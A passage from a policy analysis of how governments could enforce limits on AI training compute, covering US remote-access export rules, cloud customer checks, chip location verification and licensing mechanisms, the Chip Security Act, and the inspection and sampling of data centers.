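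The seller must obtain the data center's records of its checks on customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use. The checks must also go beyond the direct customer. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a license may be required when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.

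BIS reviews each application on its merits, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial for sales of the best chips to China. Data centers that already provide a "significant" amount of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule does not define "significant", though BIS seems to mean 12 million TPP.

The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose products, videos or other content to show to users and are a large part of ByteDance's business. The system must do nothing else, and the seller must tell BIS who the customer is and how much compute it gets. The exemption would be easy to abuse, because a cluster that ranks videos can also train a language model. It may be temporary too. Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they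 need a license, which contradicts the exemption itself.

### Was this already illegal?

BIS now says some of these rentals have required a license since 2023. It reads the older rule as covering chips exported for a Chinese company that buys a data center's capacity or uses more than half of it. A provider whose main tenant is Chinese could therefore be penalized for a deal that looked lawful when the provider signed it. BIS encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

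This reading is plausible for a data center built for one Chinese tenant, since the chips are then "for" that tenant in an ordinary sense. But BIS's earlier advice on cloud services suggests otherwise, as does its support for a bill to give it power over remote access, which it would hardly have needed if it already had that power. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 license requirement still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), but it told data centers that they could keep using chips they had already received. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of the new rule. As long as that doubt lasts, a provider may decide that the expected penalty is smaller than it looks.

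The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network and the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), does not limit this to chips abroad, so BIS could also require licenses for foreigners renting chips in the United States. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that he wanted to stop foreign rivals from remotely training "systems that evade human oversight", among other things. That aim is close to preventing dangerous training, but the bill would apply only to foreigners.

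The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, and it had not become law by mid-November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists three chip measures in the final defense package, and the bill is not among them. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to start again. Part of its purpose may survive in the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centers to that act.

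### What the limit permits

12 million TPP allows 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 750 H100s. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), these chips could perform 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP at top speed. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 35 percent utilization, the total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Proposed limits on training include 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how long a customer would need to reach these totals, and the 10^26 FLOP of a very large run, at 35 percent utilization. The last column assumes that the customer divides the work among five unlinked sites without losing efficiency.

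| Size of the training run | One site at the limit | Five sites at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 44 days | 9 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15 months | 3 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 years | 2.4 years |

The November rule limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long. It would not enforce a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, because a Chinese company could break such a ban in six weeks without needing a license for the chips. The rule would be better at enforcing a ban at 10^25 FLOP, and much better at hindering a company trying to match the largest American runs. Training with 8-bit numbers, as some developers already do for much of their training, would also double the number of operations a run could perform within the same limit.

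A Chinese company could now repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in a rented data center without exceeding the limit. DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for that run assumed a price of $2 per chip per hour, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours on its H800s. The run would take about five months on 750 H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H800s.

### Customer checks against dangerous training by anyone

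The November rule's checks concern who owns a customer, so they would not stop a French or Californian company from renting 50,000 chips for a dangerous run. To stop such runs by anyone, a government could require large cloud providers to verify every big customer's identity, record how much compute it uses, and report or refuse customers who approach a compute threshold without permission. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version that would require American providers to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

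A provider knows how many chips a customer has reserved, for how long, who pays and usually where the engineers log in. It can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and exchanging data constantly, whereas a service that answers users' questions gets busier and quieter over the day. The provider can also calculate the most computation a customer could have done. A customer with 5,000 H100s for 60 days cannot have performed more than 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 16-bit numbers, whatever code it ran.

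Providers usually do not look at a customer's code, data or model weights. Contracts and privacy laws restrict this, and many customers encrypt their data or rent whole machines and install their own software. So although a provider can tell that a customer may be training a large model, it probably cannot tell whether the model is for predicting weather or designing pathogens. A customer can also disguise the pattern of training by running other work at the same time.

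A provider also cannot see what its customer rents from others. A customer that wanted to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days could rent about 740 H100s from each of five companies, and each company would record only a fifth of the total. Dividing one run among distant sites slows it down because the chips must exchange updates over ordinary internet links, but Ansari reported that startups have already trained modest models this way. A simpler method is to train in stages, saving the partly trained model at the end of one rental and continuing at the next provider. The customer could also generate training data at one site and do its reinforcement learning at another, or use a different shell company for each contract.

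The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centers together. But the license requirement depends on what providers know, and they may not know that the sites are linked if a customer connects them itself.

Customers could split their computing use among providers to avoid notice, much as some people split up cash deposits. American banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to a single Treasury office, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime. A similar system for compute would send every provider's records to one authority, which could add up the use of customers with the same owner. It would need to cover foreign providers too, or customers could avoid it by renting from a country that does not take part. The system would work well against a solvent firm with known owners, less well against a shell company using borrowed identities, and not at all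 against a state program that uses its own data centers.

### What the checks cost

Checking every customer would be expensive, but a government can exempt small customers. Performing 10^25 FLOP on 16-bit numbers takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A university group that spends $50,000 could buy only a small fraction of that computing power, so its provider would not need to investigate it. If a full check cost $50,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, an invented but generous figure, it would add less than 1 percent to a $5.6 million bill. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, providers would have to check customers who spent a tenth as much, and the same check would add about 9 percent to their bills.

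The November rule costs some providers much more because it threatens their business with their main customers. A data center in Johor, where Chinese companies lease most of the capacity, may have relied on those leases to borrow money. Katten advises lenders to examine a borrower's export-control risks, and advises providers to include rights to audit, suspend and terminate customers in their contracts. Nvidia temporarily suspended shipments to its Southeast Asian partners after the rule came out, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

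Earlier in November, Nvidia had told operators that non-Chinese companies must account for 51 percent of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. This requirement roughly matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but not the new limit. An operator with 100,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's requirement while renting 40,000 of them to Chinese companies, which would be more than 50 times the new limit of 12 million TPP.

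Customers also lose confidentiality. Developers treat the size and timing of their training runs as trade secrets, and a provider that collects this information may be developing competing models itself, as Google and Microsoft are. Reporting to a government office instead of a provider's sales staff would help, though foreign customers may trust the government even less.

### Withdrawing access

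A cloud provider can close a customer's account within minutes, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip it has delivered. An authority that learns of a forbidden training run on rented chips while it is still going can therefore stop it without a raid, provided that the cloud provider or the government of the country where the data center is located cooperates. The customer may already have downloaded a copy of the partly trained model. To limit this risk, the provider would have to block large downloads as soon as it suspected a violation, before telling the customer.

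A mistaken suspension is also easier to correct than a mistaken seizure. If a provider wrongly suspends a customer using 750 H100s for a week, it wastes about $250,000 of computing time at $2 per chip-hour, and the customer can resume from its last saved copy. Reversing a wrongful seizure of the same chips from their owner could take months.

Rented compute can be cut off, which is a reason to offer it to a rival instead of chips, especially in a deal where access depends on obeying a limit on training. If China broke such a deal after buying a million H200s, it would keep the chips. If it had been renting them in Malaysia, it could lose access the same day, although the United States would need the Malaysian operator to comply. China's government would see this danger too. It has already discouraged purchases of American chips, and it may not want its laboratories to depend on computers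 that Washington could have switched off.

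## Controls built into the chips

A cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes because the chips never leave its building. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would give governments or manufacturers some of that control over chips that have already been sold. Some of these mechanisms would sit in the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Similar functions are common in other products. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that iPhones use one to block unauthorized apps, and that Google uses one to check remotely that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised.

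### Locating a chip by signal delay

Each of Nvidia's recent AI chips holds a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. To find out roughly where a chip is, a trusted server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds is at most 150t kilometers from the server.

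Suppose a buyer has promised to keep its chips in Johor, and the trusted server is nearby in Singapore. China's southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and the mainland is farther. A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds, and about 20 in practice because light travels more slowly in optical fiber. If the chip replies within 4 milliseconds, it is less than 600 kilometers away, so it cannot be in China.

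A slow reply proves much less. If the answer takes 15 milliseconds, the chip may have left Johor, or the network may have been busy. Congestion can only delay a signal, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. The time the chip takes to sign the number also adds to its apparent distance, by 1,500 kilometers if signing takes 10 milliseconds. The operator can safely subtract that distance only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

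*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, concludes that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to reach chips inside most data centers. The imprecision matters mainly near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in less than a millisecond to show that it was not in China.

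Chip location verification is close to ready. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, engineers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100. IAPS researchers estimate that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and might take as little as six months. The system would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers near the world's main data centers. At about $25,000 each per year, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, or 2 to 10 percent of the 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement unit. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

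### What a location check adds to enforcement

A location check makes missing chips more likely to be detected but does not stop them from working. At present, an officer usually has to visit a buyer to learn that its chips are missing. Fake equipment like that in the alleged Super Micro scheme would not pass a location check because it has no valid key.

A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet and still use it for training, which does not need an outside connection. The check would then show only that the chip has stopped responding. If a million exported chips were on the system and 1 percent were out of service at any time, 10,000 would be unresponsive on an ordinary day. A few stolen chips would go unnoticed, but the loss of 5,000 at once from one data center would stand out. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, adds that the method reveals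 little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has switched them on. Avellar and CSET recommend using it to choose which sites to inspect in person.

The biggest gain may be faster detection. If the first servers in the Super Micro case had stopped responding within weeks, the seller would have had good reason to hold back the rest. But one of the seller's executives is among the accused, so alerts should also go to someone else. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and having a certified third party run the servers.

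Detecting more diversions may not deter smugglers if authorities rarely collect fines. Suppose location checks raised the share of diversions that authorities notice from 25 percent, Epoch AI's assumption, to 90 percent, but authorities still collected the fine in only one in five of those cases. A smuggler's chance of paying would rise from 5 percent to 18 percent, still short of the 25 percent needed to deter one who doubles the price. Location checks can replace many routine visits to count chips, but authorities still need someone to punish.

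A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that tracking cannot work at scale, partly because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The H100 demonstration weakens the claim that tracking cannot work at scale, but the objection about users is correct, because chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia would pass every location check.

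### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing would make a chip stop working, or slow down greatly, unless its owner keeps renewing permission to use it. The chip generates a fresh random number, and the license issuer signs that number together with an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature, works until it has used up the allowance, and then needs a new license. Because the number changes each time, the owner cannot reuse an old license. The system is "offline" because the owner can fetch the license on another computer, so the chip never has to connect to the internet.

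If each license allowed 10^21 operations, an H100 running at full speed would use it up in about 12 days. A cluster of 25,000 H100s could then perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP before it needed new licenses, a quarter of a 10^26 run. An issuer that learned of a forbidden run could refuse the next renewal. With an allowance ten times as large, the cluster could finish the run before any renewal, so the allowance has to be small compared with the forbidden run.

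A license therefore works mainly by incapacitation. It also helps detection a little, because the issuer learns from each renewal request that somebody is still using the chip. If the issuer renewed only chips that had passed a location check, smuggled chips would lose most of their value within weeks. Such a license would work even against a shell company with no money to pay a fine. It could also replace some export refusals, since a government might allow sales to a doubtful buyer if it could stop the chips later.

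Parts of the technology exist. CNAS notes that some chip companies already sell operating licenses that let them switch off certain features remotely. Ansari describes a design in which about 10,000 small security blocks, spread across the chip, each check licenses and count down a usage allowance. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Engineers could more cheaply adapt the counters that already record the H100's operations, but these were designed for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari says that counting operations on the chip still needs research and development, and notes the lack of working prototypes.

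### Limits on linking chips together

Large training runs need many chips that exchange data quickly. A chip could allow fast connections only within an approved group, using encrypted links that outside chips cannot join. The manufacturer or government would set the maximum group size and could adjust it as training methods change. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the same links could also produce a trustworthy record of which chips worked together and protect model weights from theft.

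Suppose the limit were 256 H100s linked together. At 35 percent of top speed, a group that size would need about three and a half years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and 35 years for one of 10^26. A company could still use thousands of chips to answer customers' questions, because it can spread that work over many small groups. The limit would be a much greater burden on lawful users who need large linked clusters, such as weather forecasters.

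A hard cap built into the chips restricts training without anyone having to detect a violation. For buyers whose work fits within the limit, it could replace an outright sales ban. Its main weakness is that developers could spread training across groups of chips with slow connections between them. The cap would be harder to work around than the slow links on DeepSeek's H800s, but better algorithms would gradually make it less effective.

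### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Each of these mechanisms enforces one sort of rule, but compute thresholds and training methods keep changing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system called flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work. As Ansari describes it, a smaller "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor every instruction and data transfer entering or leaving the chip.

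A guarantee processor checks a chip's activity against a set of rules, then either issues a signed statement that the work followed them or blocks the work from continuing. If a developer has permission for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the guarantee processors in its cluster could add up their chips' operations without counting any twice, certify the total, and stop the run at the limit. The authority would learn the total without seeing the data or the model. Since the rules are software, the authority and the owner could change them by agreement without replacing the chips.

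The system would both make violations more likely to be detected and take away the ability to commit them. It could replace much of the self-reporting that threshold rules now depend on, as well as the most intrusive parts of an inspection. It is also the option furthest from use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building it into new chips, adding it to existing hardware, and changing only firmware or software. Ansari warns that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

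| Mechanism | How it works on violators | Readiness | What it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Raises detection probability | About a year or less | Routine visits to count chips |
| Expiring license | Mainly incapacitates | Needs research and development | Some refusals to sell; some seizures |
| Limit on linking chips | Incapacitates | Needs research and development | Some refusals to sell |
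| flexHEG | Both | Needs research and development | Developers' own reports; part of inspections |

### Tampering

All four mechanisms have to work while a possible violator has the chip. CNAS warns that companies do not usually design commercial security functions to resist well-funded attackers with physical access, and that existing ones would need much stronger protection. The weak point in location checks is the key, because an attacker who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. The method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

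Ansari thinks designers should aim to make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it monitors nuclear material, because no device can withstand every attack by a state. This standard is sensible for declared data centers, where an inspector will eventually look at the chip. It gives little protection against smuggling, since nobody will inspect chips in a secret data center. To stop a state program from using smuggled chips, a license would have to withstand that state's engineers, and there is no evidence yet that one could.

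A lower standard may be enough against a shell company or an ordinary firm. If it cost $10,000 to defeat the license on each $30,000 chip, a buyer of 25,000 smuggled chips would have to spend another $250 million. A state program that expected to gain $100 billion from its model would readily pay this, but many commercial buyers would not.

### Years to replace the installed chips

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more advanced mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, the chips would become widespread some time between 2032 and 2034.

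Chips already in use would remain a problem for longer. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1 percent of that compute still worked and remained outside the new system, it would be enough for eight clusters of 25,000 H100s. An agreement meant to prevent every dangerous run would have to track down the old chips or wait for them to wear out.

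Firmware updates can add location checks to some existing chips, which is a strong argument for starting with those checks. But the owner has to install the updates, which a smuggler will not do. CNAS recommends that the government promptly adopt country-level location checks and fund research on other chip controls, because a hasty design could be insecure or hard to use.

### The Chip Security Act

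Congress has taken up the location check. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the commerce secretary one year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced AI chip that goes abroad, to show whether anyone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and must use techniques that are feasible when the act takes effect. Within the same year, the secretary must issue a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there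 are signs of tampering. The 2025 version allowed 180 days for each.

The secretary would then have two years from enactment to study stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if they seem appropriate. If the act becomes law this month, basic mechanisms would be required by December 2027 and stronger ones perhaps not until December 2030. Rehman thinks this is far too slow. It is slow for a firmware update that might take six months, but fast for anything that needs a new chip.

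Much depends on which mechanism the secretary chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the companies themselves, and location signals as options. A company's own statement would hardly raise the probability of detection, and the audits need not be random. The committee's text also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported chip belongs. Without that record, no single office could tell which chips should be responding but aren't.

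The act would apply only to exported chips, so it would not help to enforce a limit on training in the United States. It would also let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster plans a tougher bill for next year that would require advanced chips to check for a valid license before going online. He had already told Reuters in 2025 that he planned to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

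Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, and says the version in the final defense package changed little in the last negotiations. As of December 4, Congress had not yet passed the package.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is the only source for the remark, but Nvidia's own products support his account.

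### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional service, later named Fleet Intelligence, that lets data center operators monitor their chips' temperature, power use and errors. TechInformed, citing Reuters, described a version that also uses signal delay to estimate which country a chip is in. Nvidia said at the time that its chips had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. The service became generally available in May 2026.

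On each server, the customer installs a small program that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The program cannot change how the chips work, and its source code is public. Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips also sign a report on their configuration, which Nvidia's service checks daily against the expected values. Nvidia does not offer this check on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. The service can therefore confirm the identity of the newest chips much better than it can for the older chips involved in many of the early smuggling cases.

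Nvidia has been requiring more of its customers to use the service. In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On November 30, as part of an expanded compliance program, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use the service so that they can show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

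The service covered more than 100,000 chips at that point, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Megaspeed alone had imported more than that, 136,000 processors, by November 2025. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it could miss a front company posing as a manufacturer or a university. Nvidia has given no starting date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and has not named a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. While its chips are scarce, Nvidia can punish a neocloud by selling it fewer of them. That threat will matter less to a shell company that plans to disappear than to a company that plans to buy again.

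### Risks to lawful users and the loss of foreign buyers

Nvidia's main objection to built-in controls is that they would give hackers a way in. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Clipper chip is a precedent for this worry. The US National Security Agency promoted this encryption device, which had a built-in way for officials to read private messages, in the 1990s, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

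The objection applies much more to licenses than to location checks. A location check doesn't require the ability to switch the chip off and reveals nothing about the work the chip is doing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that chip companies already collect far more sensitive data about their customers. With licenses, someone who attacked the issuer or stole its signing key could disable or unlock many chips at once. Mistakes could also be expensive. If the issuer wrongly failed to renew licenses for 100,000 H100s for one day, the lost computing time would be worth about $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, and any hospital or bank relying on those chips might lose much more. Longer licenses would reduce this risk, but they would also give a violator more time before the chips stopped working.

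Foreign buyers may fear deliberate interruptions more than accidents, because a government that can refuse a license during a training run can also refuse one during a trade dispute. After lawmakers proposed tracking chips in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's products. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues, much as Nvidia's Jensen Huang does, that export controls have already pushed Chinese companies toward Huawei. This argument would be stronger for a chip that Washington could turn off. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate funders.

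For the next few years, though, buyers will have few alternatives. The Chip Security Act would cover all advanced AI chips exported under American rules, so switching from Nvidia to AMD would not avoid it, and Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. Built-in controls might also win some customers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could let the United States keep selling to countries it would otherwise cut off because of smuggling. A lawful buyer in Malaysia or Thailand now waiting for a license from BIS might happily accept a location check to get the chips sooner.

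## Inspecting known data centers

Most controls that engineers could build into chips are years away, and millions of chips are already running without them. An authority therefore has to send people or install its own instruments to learn how many chips a data center holds and what they are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which an authority can demand when it suspects a violation. Only three include rerunning a developer's declared work, the most direct way to check what the chips did.

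### Declaring and counting the chips

An inspection starts with the owner declaring to the authority where its data centers are, how many AI chips each one holds and the chips' serial numbers. The owner also reports every later sale or move. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up such a registry in under a year. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so the manufacturers' records would give the authority a second list to compare with the owner's.

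An inspector then visits, counts the servers and compares the total with the declaration. A count alone would not expose fake equipment like that in the alleged Super Micro scheme, so the inspector also opens a few servers at random and checks the serial numbers inside. Anyone can copy a serial number label, so a better test is to switch the chip on and have it prove its identity with its secret key, as in a location check. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin checking identities and counts in less than a year.

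The count starts to go out of date when the inspector leaves. To keep it current, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras aimed at the racks and joint monitoring of the gates through which equipment enters and leaves, which could take up to two years to set up. The 1991 START treaty set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories in each other's countries. Ansari rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The bigger obstacle is that all of these steps require a government or company to let outsiders into its data centers.

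### Checking what the chips are computing

Even if every chip in a data center is correctly numbered, the operator could be using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators log every job and the chip-hours it used. An inspector would then add up the logged chip-hours and check whether enough are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run.

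Suppose a data center has 20,000 H100s, which supply 175 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million of those chip-hours, or 1.6 percent. To rule out one such run in a year, the operator would have to account for more than 98 percent of its chip-hours, and to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, more than 99.8 percent. Few operators keep records that good, and a low limit on training compute could make ordinary bookkeeping errors look like violations.

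The inspector also needs evidence that the log is true. One source is the electricity each chip draws, which changes with the kind of work it does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (answering users' requests and sitting idle) and used it to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had tried to disguise. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

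This is a strong result for one chip running a small model, but the monitor is some way from being a working inspection tool. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 a day. One alarm is weak evidence of the true false alarm rate, though, and an inspector could choose to respond only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together, as they would during a large training run. A more serious weakness is that the monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording is wrong, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure, so the inspector has to control what the chip does while the recording is made.

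Earlier researchers had tried to detect training itself. According to Kimpson's review, their programs were 97 or 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests but detected as little as 43 percent of training when the operator used certain disguises that were new to the programs. Learning to recognize one declared job seems easier than anticipating every way to hide a forbidden one.

An authority could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a hash (a short code computed from the data) of all this traffic. The hash does not reveal the data. If an inspector later asks about a particular day, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. Someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

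If governments needed an agreement soon, Scher and Thiergart would consider dividing data centers into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with very slow cables between the groups. This would have the same effect as a built-in limit on linking chips, but engineers could apply it to existing chips with ordinary networking equipment. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The limit would also block some lawful work, such as generating images or video.

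### Rerunning declared work

An inspector can check a declared training run directly by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the partly trained model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each one in another data center, and checks that the result matches the developer's next saved copy.

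Rerunning a sample of a training run takes much less compute than the original run. If a developer divided its run into 10,000 intervals and falsified 1 percent of them, inspectors who repeated 299 intervals would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one, using about 3 percent of the original compute. For a run of 10^25 FLOP that kept 3,700 H100s busy for 90 days, the check would take about 110 H100s for the same time.

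But an honest rerun may not match the original bit for bit, because chips round their results and small differences in the order of additions can change the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and works on reproducing the differences. Until that is reliable, an authority has to either accept results that are close, which gives cheaters some room, or insist on an exact match and risk accusing innocent developers.

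Rerunning also needs a data center that both sides trust not to leak the developer's code, and none exists. Even with such a data center, a successful rerun shows only that the declared work took place. The inspector still needs the log of chip-hours to check whether the chips had time for other work.

| Step | What the authority needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | A law or treaty | Under a year |
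| Count and serial numbers | Entry to the building | Under a year |
| Monitoring of gates | Cameras or permanent staff | Under two years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Entry, cameras and changes to the network | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Sensors and network taps | Devices that both sides trust | Research |
| Rerunning declared work | Code, data and a trusted data center | Research |

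The time estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) and assume strong political support. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) sort the available methods into six layers: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people, and governments could start on them with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Violators could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers solve a long list of problems.

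Baker and colleagues think each of the six layers, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat them all. If each layer had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, the six together would miss fewer than 2 percent of violations. But adding layers in one place does not help much if another place has none, because a violator will choose the way of cheating least likely to be noticed. That may be to use an undeclared data center.

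### How many chips to check

Inspectors cannot examine every chip in a large data center, so they check a random sample. If a share f of the chips is in breach, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of chips are in breach, 299 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If 0.1 percent are in breach, the same chance requires 2,995 checks. Dividing 3 by the share in breach gives roughly the number of checks needed for 95 percent. This number hardly depends on how many chips there are, so a data center with a million chips needs about as many checks as one with 50,000 if the same share is in breach.

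The formula assumes that a check always recognizes a breach. If it does so only 80 percent of the time, the inspector needs 373 checks instead of 299. The formula also assumes that the inspector picks chips independently. An inspector who checks 60 chips in each of five racks has checked 300 chips but sampled only five racks. If the breach consists of one rack in every hundred, the chance of finding it is about 5 percent.

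The authority has to decide how small a breach it wants to find. The IAEA faces the same decision with nuclear material, and bases its answer on what a violator could do with the missing amount. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It also sets a time limit for detecting a loss, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The limit is about a month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

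The same reasoning works for chips. At 35 percent of top speed, about 3,700 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If a million chips are under inspection, they would be 0.37 percent of the total, and about 810 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. To stop the run rather than only learn of it afterward, an authority would have to repeat the checks every few weeks.

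Larger clusters make this much harder. A cluster of 11,000 H100s would finish the same run in a month, and one of 100,000 in a little over three days. No schedule of visits can catch a three-day run in time, so an authority needs permanent instruments or staff at the biggest data centers. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would accept continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips, with inspectors present and a technical body organizing reruns of declared work.

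### What nuclear inspections cost

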